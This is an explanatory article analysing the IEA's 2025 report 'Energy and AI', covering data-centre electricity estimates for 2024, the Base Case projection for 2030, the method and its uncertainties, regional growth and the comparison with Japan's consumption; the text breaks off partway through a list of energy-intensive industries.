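# The International Energy Agency's projection of data-centre electricity use in "Energy and AI"

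## What is the report, and how firm is its figure for 2024?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy statistics, models future supply and demand, and advises governments. It has 32 member countries and 13 association countries, including China, India and Brazil. The IEA published *Energy and AI*, a special report in its *World Energy Outlook* series, on 10 April 2025. The report covers the electricity that artificial intelligence (AI) needs and how energy companies might use AI. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, writes in the foreword that the IEA produced the report because policy makers and markets had often lacked the tools to understand what AI would mean for energy.

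The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. In the Base Case, its central projection, this rises to about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the total. AI is the most important driver of the rise, and the United States and China account for nearly 80% of it. Data centres still make up less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand over those years. Three alternative cases range from about 670 to 1,260 TWh in 2030.

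Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh led the analysis under Laura Cozzi, the agency's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks. Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon were the lead authors on data-centre demand. The peer reviewers included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which have a commercial interest in the subject. They also included researchers on the energy use of computing, such as Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. The report reflects the views of the IEA's staff, its Secretariat, and not necessarily those of any member country.

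### What the figure counts

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount used over a period, and equals one billion kilowatt-hours. A data centre that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. Real sites don't run at full power all year, so anyone converting gigawatts of capacity into terawatt-hours has to know or guess what share of that capacity is used on average.

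A data centre houses servers (the computers that process data), storage drives, networking equipment, and cooling and power equipment. In modern data centres, servers use around 60% of the electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at an efficient site to more than 30% at an inefficient one.

A conventional server uses only central processing units, the general-purpose chips found in any computer. An accelerated server also has graphics processors or similar chips that do many calculations in parallel. Accelerated servers handle most AI training and much AI use. They can draw much more power than conventional servers, and one with eight accelerator chips can be rated at more than 10 kilowatts. An AI-focused data centre is one with large numbers of accelerated servers. The electricity used by AI-focused data centres differs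 from the electricity used by accelerated servers, because the data centres also use electricity for cooling and some accelerated servers are located elsewhere.

The IEA sorts data centres by who runs them. Businesses and institutions run enterprise data centres for their own use; these held 85% of the world's capacity in 2005 and hold about 28% now. Colocation and service provider data centres hold 36% and rent customers either space for their own machines or both space and machines. Hyperscale data centres, the enormous ones run by companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, hold 37%.

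Two ratios connect the equipment to the electricity bill. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.41 means 0.41 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overheads on top of every kilowatt-hour of computing. The load factor is the average power drawn over a year as a share of installed capacity, the rated power of the equipment in place. The IEA's annex gives these values for 2024:

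| Type of data centre | Installed capacity (GW) | PUE | Load factor | Electricity use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 36 | 1.14 | 53% | 166 |
| Colocation and service provider | 35 | 1.53 | 48% | 144 |
| Enterprise | 27 | 1.92 | 45% | 106 |
| All | 97 | 1.41 | 49% | 416 |

In the bottom row, 97 GW times 8.76 thousand hours in a year times 0.49 is 416 TWh, which the main text rounds to 415. Servers can be busy less than half the time and still have a load factor near one half, because even a modern server draws around 35% of its rated power while idle. Enterprise data centres use less than 20% of their computing resources on average.

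The figure covers only electricity used in data centres. It leaves out the transmission networks that carry data to users, such as 5G masts, and users' own phones and laptops, even when those run AI. The annex's list of modelled equipment also has no entry for cryptocurrency mining, which some older figures include. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than a hundred publications, lists a 2024 IEA estimate of 460 TWh for 2022. About 110 TWh of that was cryptocurrency mining, so the lower figure of 415 TWh for 2024 does not show that data-centre use fell.

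### Growth since 2005

The IEA estimates that data-centre electricity use grew by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024. Demand for digital services boomed in the first period too, with internet traffic rising by more than 25% a year, but electricity use grew slowly because there was a lot of waste to eliminate. Companies moved work from small, inefficient server rooms to big shared sites, and hardware improved, especially by drawing less power when idle.

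From about 2017 the savings no longer kept up. The IEA points to cloud computing, online media, social media and AI. The world's stock of servers had grown by 4% a year in the earlier decade and grew by 8% a year from 2015 to 2023, and the capacity of accelerated servers expanded four times as fast as that of servers overall. (The agency's 2026 update puts consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.)

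The executive summary of "Energy and AI" puts growth at around 12% a year "since 2017", while the chapter on demand gives 12% a year over "the last five years". The annex lists 269 TWh for 2020, 361 for 2023 and 416 for 2024. Growth from 2020 to 2024 was therefore 11.5% a year, close to 12%, with a faster 15% in the final year. The two statements can both be true if growth was fairly steady at 12% a year from 2017, which would also fit the 10% average since 2015. The annex has no value for 2017 or 2019, so it cannot confirm either starting point.

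A bigger reason for caution is that the IEA's estimates for past years keep changing. The IEA attributes around 250 TWh of growth to the years 2014 to 2024, which leaves roughly 165 TWh for 2014. Its own 2017 model gave 194 TWh for that year, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. Earlier IEA publications gave 200 to 250 TWh for 2020, but the annex now gives 269 TWh. Together, these revisions make growth between 2014 and 2020 look steeper than it did in the older figures. The new estimates may well be better, but a growth rate calculated from them depends on the accuracy of two modelled values.

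### Why these are estimates

The IEA's figure for 2024 is an estimate, and the report acknowledges this in a passage headed "All historical data are estimates, not measurements". Very few governments require operators to report their electricity use, and national statistics usually count data centres within the commercial buildings sector. The agency therefore calculates their use from server shipments and assumptions about how the servers run, and this calculation can go wrong in several places.

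Electricity use is hard to estimate from data-centre capacity. A data centre's maximum designed capacity is what it could hold when full, but operators fill new buildings gradually, and property firms and consultants don't use the term "capacity" consistently. Converting gigawatts into annual electricity use also requires a load factor, the average share of capacity in use. Kamiya and Coroamă's table converts a Boston Consulting Group figure of 60 GW for 2023 into 526 TWh, which assumes that all 60 GW is in use all year. At the IEA's load factor, the same capacity would use about 258 TWh.

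Using outdated PUE values causes a smaller but still noticeable error. The IEA estimates that computing equipment used 295 TWh in 2024. Multiplying that by the 2020 average PUE of 1.53 instead of 1.41 raises the total by 35 TWh, about half of what all of Europe's data centres use.

The worst gap in the data is probably the number of accelerated servers, because they draw so much power and so few people know how many there are. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explains that market analysts estimate shipments in part by dividing estimated sales revenue by a modelled average price. Companies that design their own AI chips rarely disclose how many they install. The laboratory's estimates for past years were slightly lower than in its previous edition, mainly because the reported shipments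 of graphics processors for 2023 and 2024 had been revised down after those years ended.

Masanet, Nuoa Lei and Koomey had asked for better data in the journal *Joule* in 2024. In their summary, which Koomey reproduces in *Our new article in Joule*, they concede that models of this kind will never predict the future perfectly, but warn that without better data analysts may have to take shortcuts that are harder to defend. As a warning, they cite crypto mining, whose electricity use rose rapidly after a long quiet period while analysts struggled to explain the growth to policy makers.

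### How far the estimates spread

The published estimates for 2023 that Kamiya and Coroamă collected range from 190 to 2,000 TWh. Most of this tenfold spread comes from one method, which extrapolates from a starting estimate using a proxy such as internet traffic or a fixed growth rate. All seven of the studies they graded lowest use this method, and their estimates range from 480 to 2,000 TWh. The 22 studies with better grades range from 190 to 560 TWh. Of these, the eight graded "high" range from 210 to 440 TWh, with an average of 335 TWh.

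Traffic is a poor proxy for a data centre's electricity use, which depends mostly on how much its servers compute and how much data it stores. The best-known study based on traffic, by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler in 2015, projected nearly 3,000 TWh for 2030 in its "expected" case. Five years later, Andrae cut that projection to 974 TWh.

Kamiya and Coroamă acknowledge that the grades are subjective. Each of them scored every study from experience, and then they resolved their differences. The method counted towards the grade, so it is unsurprising that the low grades are concentrated in one method. The track record still supports the grades. Andrae and Edler gave a range of 345 to 1,200 TWh for 2020, while a later study that drew on reported data from many of the largest operators found 223 TWh.

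Kamiya and Coroamă also estimated the 2023 total in two other ways. Adding up the best national and regional studies gave 290 to 470 TWh, with 360 as the best guess. The second method began with 60 large operators, whose data centres used around 200 TWh in total, based partly on disclosures and partly on Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimates where disclosures were missing. Assuming that these companies make up 70 to 90% of the hyperscale and colocation markets gives 220 to 285 TWh. Enterprise data centres add 71 TWh, on the assumption that their use hasn't changed since 2018, and smaller categories add 10 to 20. The result is 300 to 380 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă adopt this range as their overall conclusion, so its narrowness comes from the company-based method, which relies on a guess about market coverage.

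The IEA's figure of 361 TWh for 2023 falls inside that range, though the totals agree more closely than their components. The IEA puts enterprise data centres at about 100 TWh, some 30 TWh more than Kamiya and Coroamă assume.

The agreement between the studies offers some reassurance, but less than their number suggests. Kamiya contributed to the analysis and drafting of *Energy and AI*, and Coroamă was one of its peer reviewers. More importantly, several of the highly graded studies use the same sources as the IEA, namely shipment data from the market research firm IDC and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's modelling approach. If IDC has miscounted servers, the estimates that rely on its data will all be wrong. The company disclosures are the most valuable check because they don't depend on shipment counts.

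There is less evidence for 2024 itself. Smith and colleagues, using newer data and much the same method, put US consumption at 192 TWh, 5% above the IEA's 183 TWh. The gap was wider for 2023, with 176 TWh in the laboratory's earlier edition and 154 TWh in the IEA's annex. Applying the IEA's own 15% growth to Kamiya and Coroamă's global range for 2023 gives between about 345 and 440 TWh for 2024. That range seems a fair guide to the uncertainty in the IEA's global figure of 415 TWh. The order of magnitude is not in serious doubt, but the last two digits are very uncertain.

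### What operators have to disclose

Better figures would have to come from the operators. In the European Union, the revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing power to publish their energy performance every year. 4E TCP's *Public Data On Data Centre Energy Use* (2025), a brief from an energy-efficiency programme under the IEA's auspices, found public data on individual data centres in only twelve US states, counties and cities, plus an aggregate for France. The American schemes together recorded about 3 TWh in 2022, and many owners who should have reported did not.

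In March the US federal energy statistics agency, the EIA (2026), launched three pilot studies of data-centre energy use, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Participation was voluntary, and each company had to describe only one of its data centres. The agency then told senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency proposed the survey on 27 November. It would be annual, cover data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, and replace estimates with data from each facility. The agency is taking comments until 26 January 2027 and hopes to begin the survey that year. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would also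 make the agency include computing sites in its regular electricity statistics.

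## How does the Base Case reach 945 TWh, and how much of the rise comes from AI servers?

The IEA projects electricity use in 2030 with the same shipment-based model it uses for 2024. It counts servers, estimates how much power each one draws, and adds storage, networking and cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed this bottom-up method over two decades of studies of the United States. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with top-down methods, which start from surveys and national statistics. A bottom-up model leaves out proposed data centres that haven't yet found a power supplier, so it avoids one common cause of overestimates. But it needs a long list of inputs, many of them proprietary.

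### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The calculation starts with annual server shipments. IDC supplies figures for 2019 to 2028, and the IEA compares them with data from other analysts, including Omdia and SemiAnalysis. After 2028, the IEA assumes that the trend continues.

The number of servers in use depends on how many are shipped and how long owners keep them. In the Base Case, this number grows by more than 60% by 2030, with about a third of the growth coming from longer server lifetimes. Accelerated servers remain less than 10% of the total, but their average rated power is rising substantially as servers with eight accelerator chips make up a growing share. An eight-chip server can be rated at more than five times the power of a two-chip server, which is rated below 2 kilowatts (kW).

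The next step is to estimate how much power a server draws on average over the year:

$$P_{\text{average}} = (P_{\text{max}} - P_{\text{idle}}) \times u + P_{\text{idle}}$$

Here P_max is the server's maximum power draw in operation, P_idle is its draw when it has no useful work, and u is its utilisation, the share of its computing ability in use. A server with a maximum of 10 kW, idle power of 35% of that maximum and utilisation of 50% draws 3.5 kW at all times plus half of the remaining 6.5 kW, or 6.75 kW in total. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 59 megawatt-hours (MWh). If utilisation fell to 20%, the server would do 60% less work but use only 29% less electricity.

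The IEA models storage and networking in less detail because they use less power. It estimates the stock of storage drives from shipments of hard disks and an assumed split between hard disks and solid-state drives. It estimates networking equipment from the number of network ports per server and assumes the equipment is always fully in use. The estimate for InfiniBand, a type of fast network link, depends only on the number of accelerated servers.

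The IEA then divides the equipment among regions, mainly using IDC's regional market data, and among the three types of data centre. It multiplies the electricity use of the equipment by the PUE of each type, and adds up the results:

$$E_{\text{data centres}} = \sum_i (E_{\text{server},i} + E_{\text{storage},i} + E_{\text{network},i}) \times \text{PUE}_i$$

Here i is the type of data centre. PUE also varies by region, because a hot climate requires more cooling. At the hyperscale average PUE of 1.14, the server in the example accounts for about 67 MWh a year instead of 59.

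### Rebuilding the total for 2030

The headline figure can be checked against the annex, which gives an installed capacity of 226 GW and a load factor of 48% for 2030. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 950 TWh. The annex lists 946 TWh, and rounding explains the difference. In 2024, capacity was 97 GW and the load factor was 49%, so almost all the growth in electricity use comes from capacity more than doubling.

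The average PUE falls from 1.41 in 2024 to 1.29 in 2030, which saves about 90 TWh in 2030, when computing equipment uses 733 TWh. The IEA attributes this mainly to better cooling and management, and much less to work moving from enterprise sites to more efficient ones. The annex supports that explanation, because the 2030 average would still be 1.41 if each type of data centre kept its 2024 PUE, so the change in the mix contributes almost nothing. Enterprise data centres in fact double their electricity use in the Base Case, from 106 to 213 TWh.

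### Which equipment uses the extra 530 TWh

The IEA attributes almost half of the rise to accelerated servers and around 20% to conventional ones. Its growth rates, 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% for conventional ones, allow a rough check of these shares. In 2024, accelerated servers used about 62 TWh, which was 15% of all data-centre electricity and 24% of server electricity, so conventional servers used about 198 TWh. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying the growth rates to these amounts, with infrastructure taken from the annex and the remainder assigned to other computing equipment.

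| Equipment | IEA's share of the rise | Recalculated rise, 2024 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated servers | Almost half | 239 TWh (45%) |
| Conventional servers | About 20% | 134 TWh (25%) |
| Storage and networking | About 10% | 65 TWh (12%) |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | About 20% | 92 TWh (17%) |

Accelerated servers reach about 300 TWh in 2030, and their share of the rise is consistent with the IEA's description. For conventional servers, the stated growth rate implies a share closer to 25% than to the IEA's 20%. Rounding could explain most of that gap, since using the lowest values that round to the stated inputs reduces the share to about 22%.

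The electricity use of accelerated servers increases almost fivefold, roughly in line with their capacity, because the IEA thinks they are already heavily used and have little idle power left to save. Conventional servers' capacity increases by a factor of 1.8 and their electricity use by about 1.7, because the IEA expects them to draw less power when idle. By 2030, accelerated servers would make up less than a tenth of the world's servers but use about half of all server electricity.

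The figures for accelerated servers exclude the electricity used to cool them. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of about 1.14 for American data centres that serve AI equipment, now and in 2030. At that ratio, accelerated servers and their cooling would account for about 270 TWh of the rise, or roughly half. Applying the American figure to the whole world probably understates the electricity used for cooling.

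### How much of this is AI?

The electricity use of accelerated servers only approximates that of AI, because some scientific computing uses accelerated servers and some AI models run on conventional ones. The Berkeley model has a separate category for servers configured for AI with extra memory and networking but no accelerator chips. Data-centre operators that rent out space or machines often don't know what their customers are running. Estimates also define "AI" differently, and some leave out older techniques.

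The IEA has published two other measures that are easy to mistake for the electricity use of accelerated servers. At the launch of *Energy and AI*, it said that demand from "AI-optimised data centres" would more than quadruple by 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The IEA's update a year later, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), projects that "AI-focused data centres" will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their use in 2025. This measure covers whole sites, not only the accelerated servers in them.

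The two site-based measures may well describe the same thing. The IEA reports that electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If it then triples, it will reach 4.5 times its 2024 level, which fits "more than quadruple". These figures also imply that the sites used only about 100 TWh in 2024.

AI's share of the rise depends on whether it is measured by accelerated servers or by AI-focused data centres. In 2030 accelerated servers alone would use about a third of all data-centre electricity, while AI-focused data centres would use about half. The servers account for 45% of the growth from 2024, and AI-focused data centres account for roughly two thirds. The 45% figure is probably the low end for AI's share of the growth. The higher figure includes some non-AI work at AI-focused data centres but leaves out AI that runs elsewhere.

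### Weak points in the method

The IEA applies Berkeley's US estimates of server lifetimes, power draw, idle power and utilisation worldwide, because comparable data for other countries barely exist. As a result, load factors for 2024 fall between 46% and 50% in every region. This narrow range reflects the IEA's assumptions and gives very little information about how operators in, say, China or Africa run their machines. If Chinese data centres had a load factor of 40% in 2030 instead of 47%, the world total would be about 40 TWh lower.

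The American estimates are uncertain, especially for inference, the day-to-day use of trained AI models. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that AI servers doing inference had an average utilisation of 40%, based on conversations with industry experts. For the 2026 edition, other experts told Smith and colleagues that this was much too high, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them underused the rest of the time. The laboratory now assumes that utilisation will rise to only 20% by 2030, though there is still hardly any measured data to support either figure.

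Idle power is just as uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but some experts suggested the share could reach 50% in commercial use, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation to 30% adds 20.6% to the laboratory's figure for American data centres in 2030 with the same servers installed, so even a perfect server count would leave a large error in the electricity figure.

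The IEA relies on shipment forecasts because servers are the main users of electricity in data centres, and because firms that track the industry know something about orders and factory output. Shehabi and colleagues consider near-term forecasts reasonably reliable, since buyers have already signed contracts. Forecasts for 2030 lack that advantage. Smith and colleagues estimate that products are ordered six months to two years ahead, and IDC's forecasts in the 2025 report stop at 2028. If total electricity use grew at a steady 15% a year, more than two fifths of the rise would occur in 2029 and 2030, the years for which the IEA is extending a trend.

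IDC's forecasts also change a lot. Between editions of the Berkeley report, the firm cut its estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue projections. The two changes are compatible because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. IDC now counts future high-end chips in equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300, based on their silicon area. Power consumption rises with that area, so the new unit is better suited to energy forecasts. Combining an old chip count with the power draw of the new chips would give a figure that was far too high.

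Neither equation directly models demand for AI, such as how many questions people ask a chatbot or how much electricity an answer takes. The IEA explains that AI models differ greatly and that data on their use and energy needs are scarce, so it uses the shipment forecasts to represent demand. Those forecasts rely on what chip buyers expect to need. If the buyers overestimate demand for AI, the Base Case will overestimate electricity use.

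As a plausibility check, the IEA calculated that AI could generate about 4,250 trillion words, 55 trillion images or 950 million hours of video with 100 TWh. Netflix subscribers watched around 94 billion hours in the second half of 2024, so generating even 1% as much video would take nearly all of the 100 TWh. AI could therefore use hundreds of terawatt-hours if AI-generated video became popular, but the calculation doesn't estimate how much video people will want.

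### Why more efficient AI may not reduce the total

The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task is falling by a factor of ten or more per year. Google reported that the energy used for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). Part of the decline comes from hardware, as leading AI chips do 30 to 40% more computation per unit of energy each year. Software has delivered some of the largest gains, as companies use smaller models, process many requests together ("batching") and reuse earlier calculations ("caching").

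Simple text questions are now a minor part of the total. The IEA calculates that 10 billion AI queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of data-centre electricity use in 2025. Accelerated servers used about 62 TWh in 2024, so most of their electricity must go to other work, such as training, video or recommendation systems, or to idle servers. Training is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Smith and colleagues attribute about 35% of the power of American AI servers to it in 2024 and expect that share to fall to 20% in 2030. AI companies haven't published a breakdown.

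AI tasks are also becoming more energy-intensive. *Energy and AI* found that generating a six-second, low-quality video took about 115 Wh, several hundred times as much as generating text with a small language model. Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, can also use a lot of electricity. The IEA's 2026 estimates range from 0.05 Wh for a short text from a medium-sized model to 50 Wh for an agent that reasons at length before each step. Switching from the first to the second would cancel out three years of tenfold annual efficiency improvements. However, the IEA calculated the agent figure based on four to six calls to a model and offers it only as an order of magnitude.

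Measurements of AI agents' energy use are still rare. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, describes the subject as "largely unexplored" and recommends measuring the energy per successful task. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues gave an agent 50 software problems to solve on a server with two recent Nvidia chips and measured the whole machine's electricity use. Each problem took 2,989 kilojoules on average, or about 830 Wh, which is more than 3,000 times Google's figure for a text prompt.

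Multiplying 830 Wh by the number of agents in the world would probably overstate their energy use, because the server handled one request at a time and its graphics processors sat nearly idle whenever the agent ran a test or searched a file. A commercial service would fill those gaps with other customers' work. When Luo and colleagues ran many chat requests together on the same machine, it used 63 times less energy for each token, the small unit of text that a model produces. At that rate the agent's output would have taken about 13 Wh. That figure is too low for an agent, which has to process much longer inputs than a chatbot, so the energy used in a busy data centre probably lies between 13 and 830 Wh.

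Caching reduces the computation needed for those long inputs. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where a typical agent request contains 68,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 or fewer in chat. The system can reuse its earlier work for about 93% of the tokens in the agent request, leaving only 5,000 to process. Ignoring caching would therefore overestimate electricity use, but the IEA measured only the graphics processors for its comparisons of tasks, which underestimates it. On the server that Luo and colleagues tested, measuring only these processors would have missed 41 to 45% of the electricity.

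These efficiency gains reduce total electricity use only if companies buy fewer servers, retire some, or leave them idle for longer, and idle servers still draw power. A server that becomes twice as efficient can answer twice as many questions, and if demand rises enough to keep it busy, it uses about as much electricity as before. Lower prices also increase use, which economists call a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving.

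In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed far less computation than its rivals. Shares in major designers of AI chips were down about 20% a week later, apparently because investors expected more efficient models to reduce demand for chips. The IEA took the opposite view in its report that April, arguing that cheaper models would encourage greater use and that reasoning models like DeepSeek's needed more energy for each answer. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in the year before its 2026 update. This shows that demand was growing fast enough to offset large efficiency gains, but it doesn't prove that those gains caused the growth, since the models also became more capable.

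The wide range of energy measurements for agents is a good reason to count servers, as the IEA does. At 830 Wh per task, 330 million coding tasks a day would use 100 TWh in a year, before cooling. At 13 Wh, it would take 21 billion tasks a day to use the same amount. A forecast based on tasks would require guessing both their number and the energy per task, which is uncertain by a factor of about 60. Shipment forecasts have errors too, but factory capacity and buyers' budgets limit how many chips can ship.

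## Where does the growth fall, and what does the comparison with Japan show?

In the Base Case, the United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth. The table below uses the regional figures in the IEA's annex, where China includes Hong Kong, and Europe includes the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. The last three columns are calculated from those figures.

| Region | 2024 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Rise (TWh) | Share of 2024 consumption | Share of the rise |
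|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 426 | 243 | 44% | 46% |
| China | 102 | 277 | 175 | 25% | 33% |
| Europe | 68 | 113 | 45 | 16% | 8% |
| Rest of Asia Pacific | 48 | 101 | 53 | 12% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 15 | 29 | 14 | 4% | 3% |
| World | 416 | 946 | 530 | 100% | 100% |

The United States' share of the projected growth in data-centre electricity use is almost equal to its share of 2024 consumption, which the IEA rounds to 45%, so its share of the world total barely changes by 2030. China's share of the total rises from 25% to 29%. Europe's falls from 16% to 12%, even though its data centres use two thirds more electricity than in 2024.

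Very little of the growth is in poorer regions. Combined use in Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America rises from under 5 TWh to about 9 TWh, and this increase is less than 1% of the world's. Emerging and developing economies other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data-centre capacity. India's data centres used only about 9 TWh in 2024, though the IEA expects their capacity to more than double by 2030.

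Consumption per person varies even more. In 2024 data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person in the United States, slightly under 100 kWh in Europe, 70 kWh in China and less than 1 kWh in Africa. The IEA expects consumption per person to exceed 1,200 kWh in the United States by 2030, and to reach 270 kWh in Japan, 200 kWh in China and 165 kWh in Europe. These figures depend on where the servers are, and many of the servers' users live in other countries.

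The IEA equates 1,200 kWh, one person's share of data-centre electricity, to 10% of what a whole American household uses in a year. But the average American household has about 2.5 people, so its combined share would be closer to a quarter of what it uses at home.

The Chinese figures are probably the least reliable of the large ones. The IEA warns that "substantial data gaps" make China's consumption hard to estimate. If the 2024 figure were 20% too high and the growth rate stayed the same, China's 2030 figure would fall by about 46 TWh, roughly Europe's entire projected rise. The world total might change much less, because the server count is worldwide and any servers wrongly assigned to China would still be running elsewhere. For its finer regional breakdown, the IEA relies partly on market revenue data and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption, so figures for smaller countries deserve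 extra caution.

### Why the same growth weighs more in some countries

Data centres account for just under a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. The share is about 5% in emerging and developing economies, more than 20% in advanced economies and nearly half in the United States. In the IEA's press release for the report, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, Birol puts the share at more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia.

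These shares depend heavily on how fast all other demand is growing. China's data centres add almost three quarters as much electricity use as America's, but China is also rapidly adding factories, air conditioners and electric cars. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, an IEA forecast from 2026, projects that total demand will rise between 2025 and 2030 by about 2,600 TWh in China and just over 420 TWh in the United States. With growth in 2025 included, the increases since 2024 are roughly 3,100 TWh and 500 TWh. Data centres would account for about 6% of China's growth and a little under half of America's. This calculation combines a 2025 projection for data centres with a later forecast for total demand, but the American result agrees with the IEA's original claim.

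Data centres account for a higher share of demand growth in Japan than in the United States because Japan's total demand is hardly growing. Its data centres add about 15 TWh, a sixteenth of the American rise. If that is more than half of Japan's growth, total demand rises by less than 30 TWh in six years. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives a similar picture in *10 questions for understanding the current energy situation* (2026), which includes a forecast from the national grid coordinator that demand will rise by only 5% in the ten years to 2035. The ministry expects new data centres and chip factories to make overall demand rise again.

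Malaysia's share is unusual for an emerging economy. The IEA describes a regional data-centre hub in Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. It expects data centres' electricity demand in Southeast Asia to more than double by 2030.

### Cars, air conditioners and clusters

In the Base Case, electric transport, household appliances and air conditioning each add more to world electricity demand by 2030 than data centres do. Industry adds the most, even without steel, chemicals and cement, which the IEA counts separately as "heavy industry". Data centres add more than heavy industry, and more than space and water heating. They played a smaller part between 2014 and 2024, when they accounted for only about 4% of the increase in demand. Air conditioning added around 700 TWh over that period, nearly three times as much as data centres.

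An extra terawatt-hour for data centres can still be harder to supply than one for cars. Drivers charge electric vehicles at millions of points across a country, while a large AI-focused data centre can draw 100 megawatts or more at one site. Such a data centre uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction when the IEA wrote its report would use as much as 2 million households do. A country may have enough power stations to supply such a site but lack the lines to deliver the electricity. A data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

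Data centres also tend to be built near each other, so national averages don't show most of the pressure they put on local electricity supplies. Nearly half of American capacity is in five regional clusters. Data centres used about 4% of the country's electricity in 2024, but 25% of Virginia's and more than 10% in five other states. In Ireland they used around 20% of the metered supply.

Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre cluster, has over 5 GW of installed capacity and more than 3 GW under development. In the 1990s it became one of the four original points where American internet networks connected. Virginia expanded its tax exemption for data-centre equipment after losing a billion-dollar project to North Carolina in 2009, and local governments sped up approvals. Its cables, trained workers and favourable rules then attracted more companies.

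AI could weaken this pattern, because models don't have to be trained close to users. Developers have announced large projects in Las Vegas and El Paso, where land and renewable power are cheap. But half of the American capacity under development is in markets that already have more than 1 GW, so much of the growth is still in established clusters.

### Is it really slightly more than Japan?

The IEA's best-known comparison is that the world's data centres will use "slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption today" in 2030. Japan's economy ministry (METI) puts the country's demand at 880 TWh in fiscal year 2024, which ended ten days before the IEA published *Energy and AI*. The projected 945 TWh is 7% higher, so "slightly more" is fair. The two organisations define demand in much the same way, as electricity generated minus what power stations use and what the grid loses, though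 the IEA also adjusts for trade between countries.

Other official figures change the comparison. Japan generated 991 TWh that year, according to METI's *FY2024 Energy Supply and Demand Report (Revised Report)* (2026), and data centres would use about 5% less than that. The grid coordinator's forecast starts at 803 TWh in 2025, probably because it leaves out electricity that factories generate for themselves. Data centres would use 18% more than that. The 880 TWh figure best matches the IEA's definition.

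The comparison covers all data centres, including those that store email or process bank payments. AI-focused data centres would use about half as much electricity in 2030 as Japan does today, based on the IEA's 2026 projection of 465 TWh. Accelerated servers would use about 300 TWh before cooling, or about a third as much as Japan.

The comparison also covers only electricity, which makes up less than a third of the energy that Japanese homes, businesses and vehicles use. The rest is mostly fuel, such as petrol for cars and gas for heating. METI puts Japan's final energy consumption, the energy delivered to users in all forms, at the equivalent of 290 billion litres of crude oil, or about 3,100 TWh at the ministry's conversion rate of 38.7 megajoules per litre. The world's data centres would use about 30% as much energy in 2030 as Japan does now.

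ITPro's headline, *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*, replaced data centres with AI and electricity with energy, although the article quotes Birol's correct version a few lines later. The Taipei Times (2025) made the same two substitutions in its opening sentence. "Energy" isn't misleading in the title of Chen (2025), *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, because data centres run almost entirely on electricity and the title compares their use only with their own earlier use. It is misleading in a comparison with a country that also burns a lot of fuel.

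The Japan Times (2025) made a similar mistake with the world total, reporting that data centres would consume about 3% of global energy by 2030. The IEA's figure is just under 3% of global electricity. In its 2026 forecast, the IEA expects electricity to make up 24% of the energy delivered to users in 2030, so data centres would account for about 0.7% of that energy, roughly a quarter of the share the newspaper reported.

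### Which industries do American data centres overtake?

The IEA also projects that American data centres will use more electricity in 2030 than the production of aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals "and all other energy-intensive goods combined". This sounds like most of American industry, but the IEA's definition covers only five branches:

- iron and steel
- chemicals
- non-metallic minerals, including cement
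- non-ferrous metals, including aluminium
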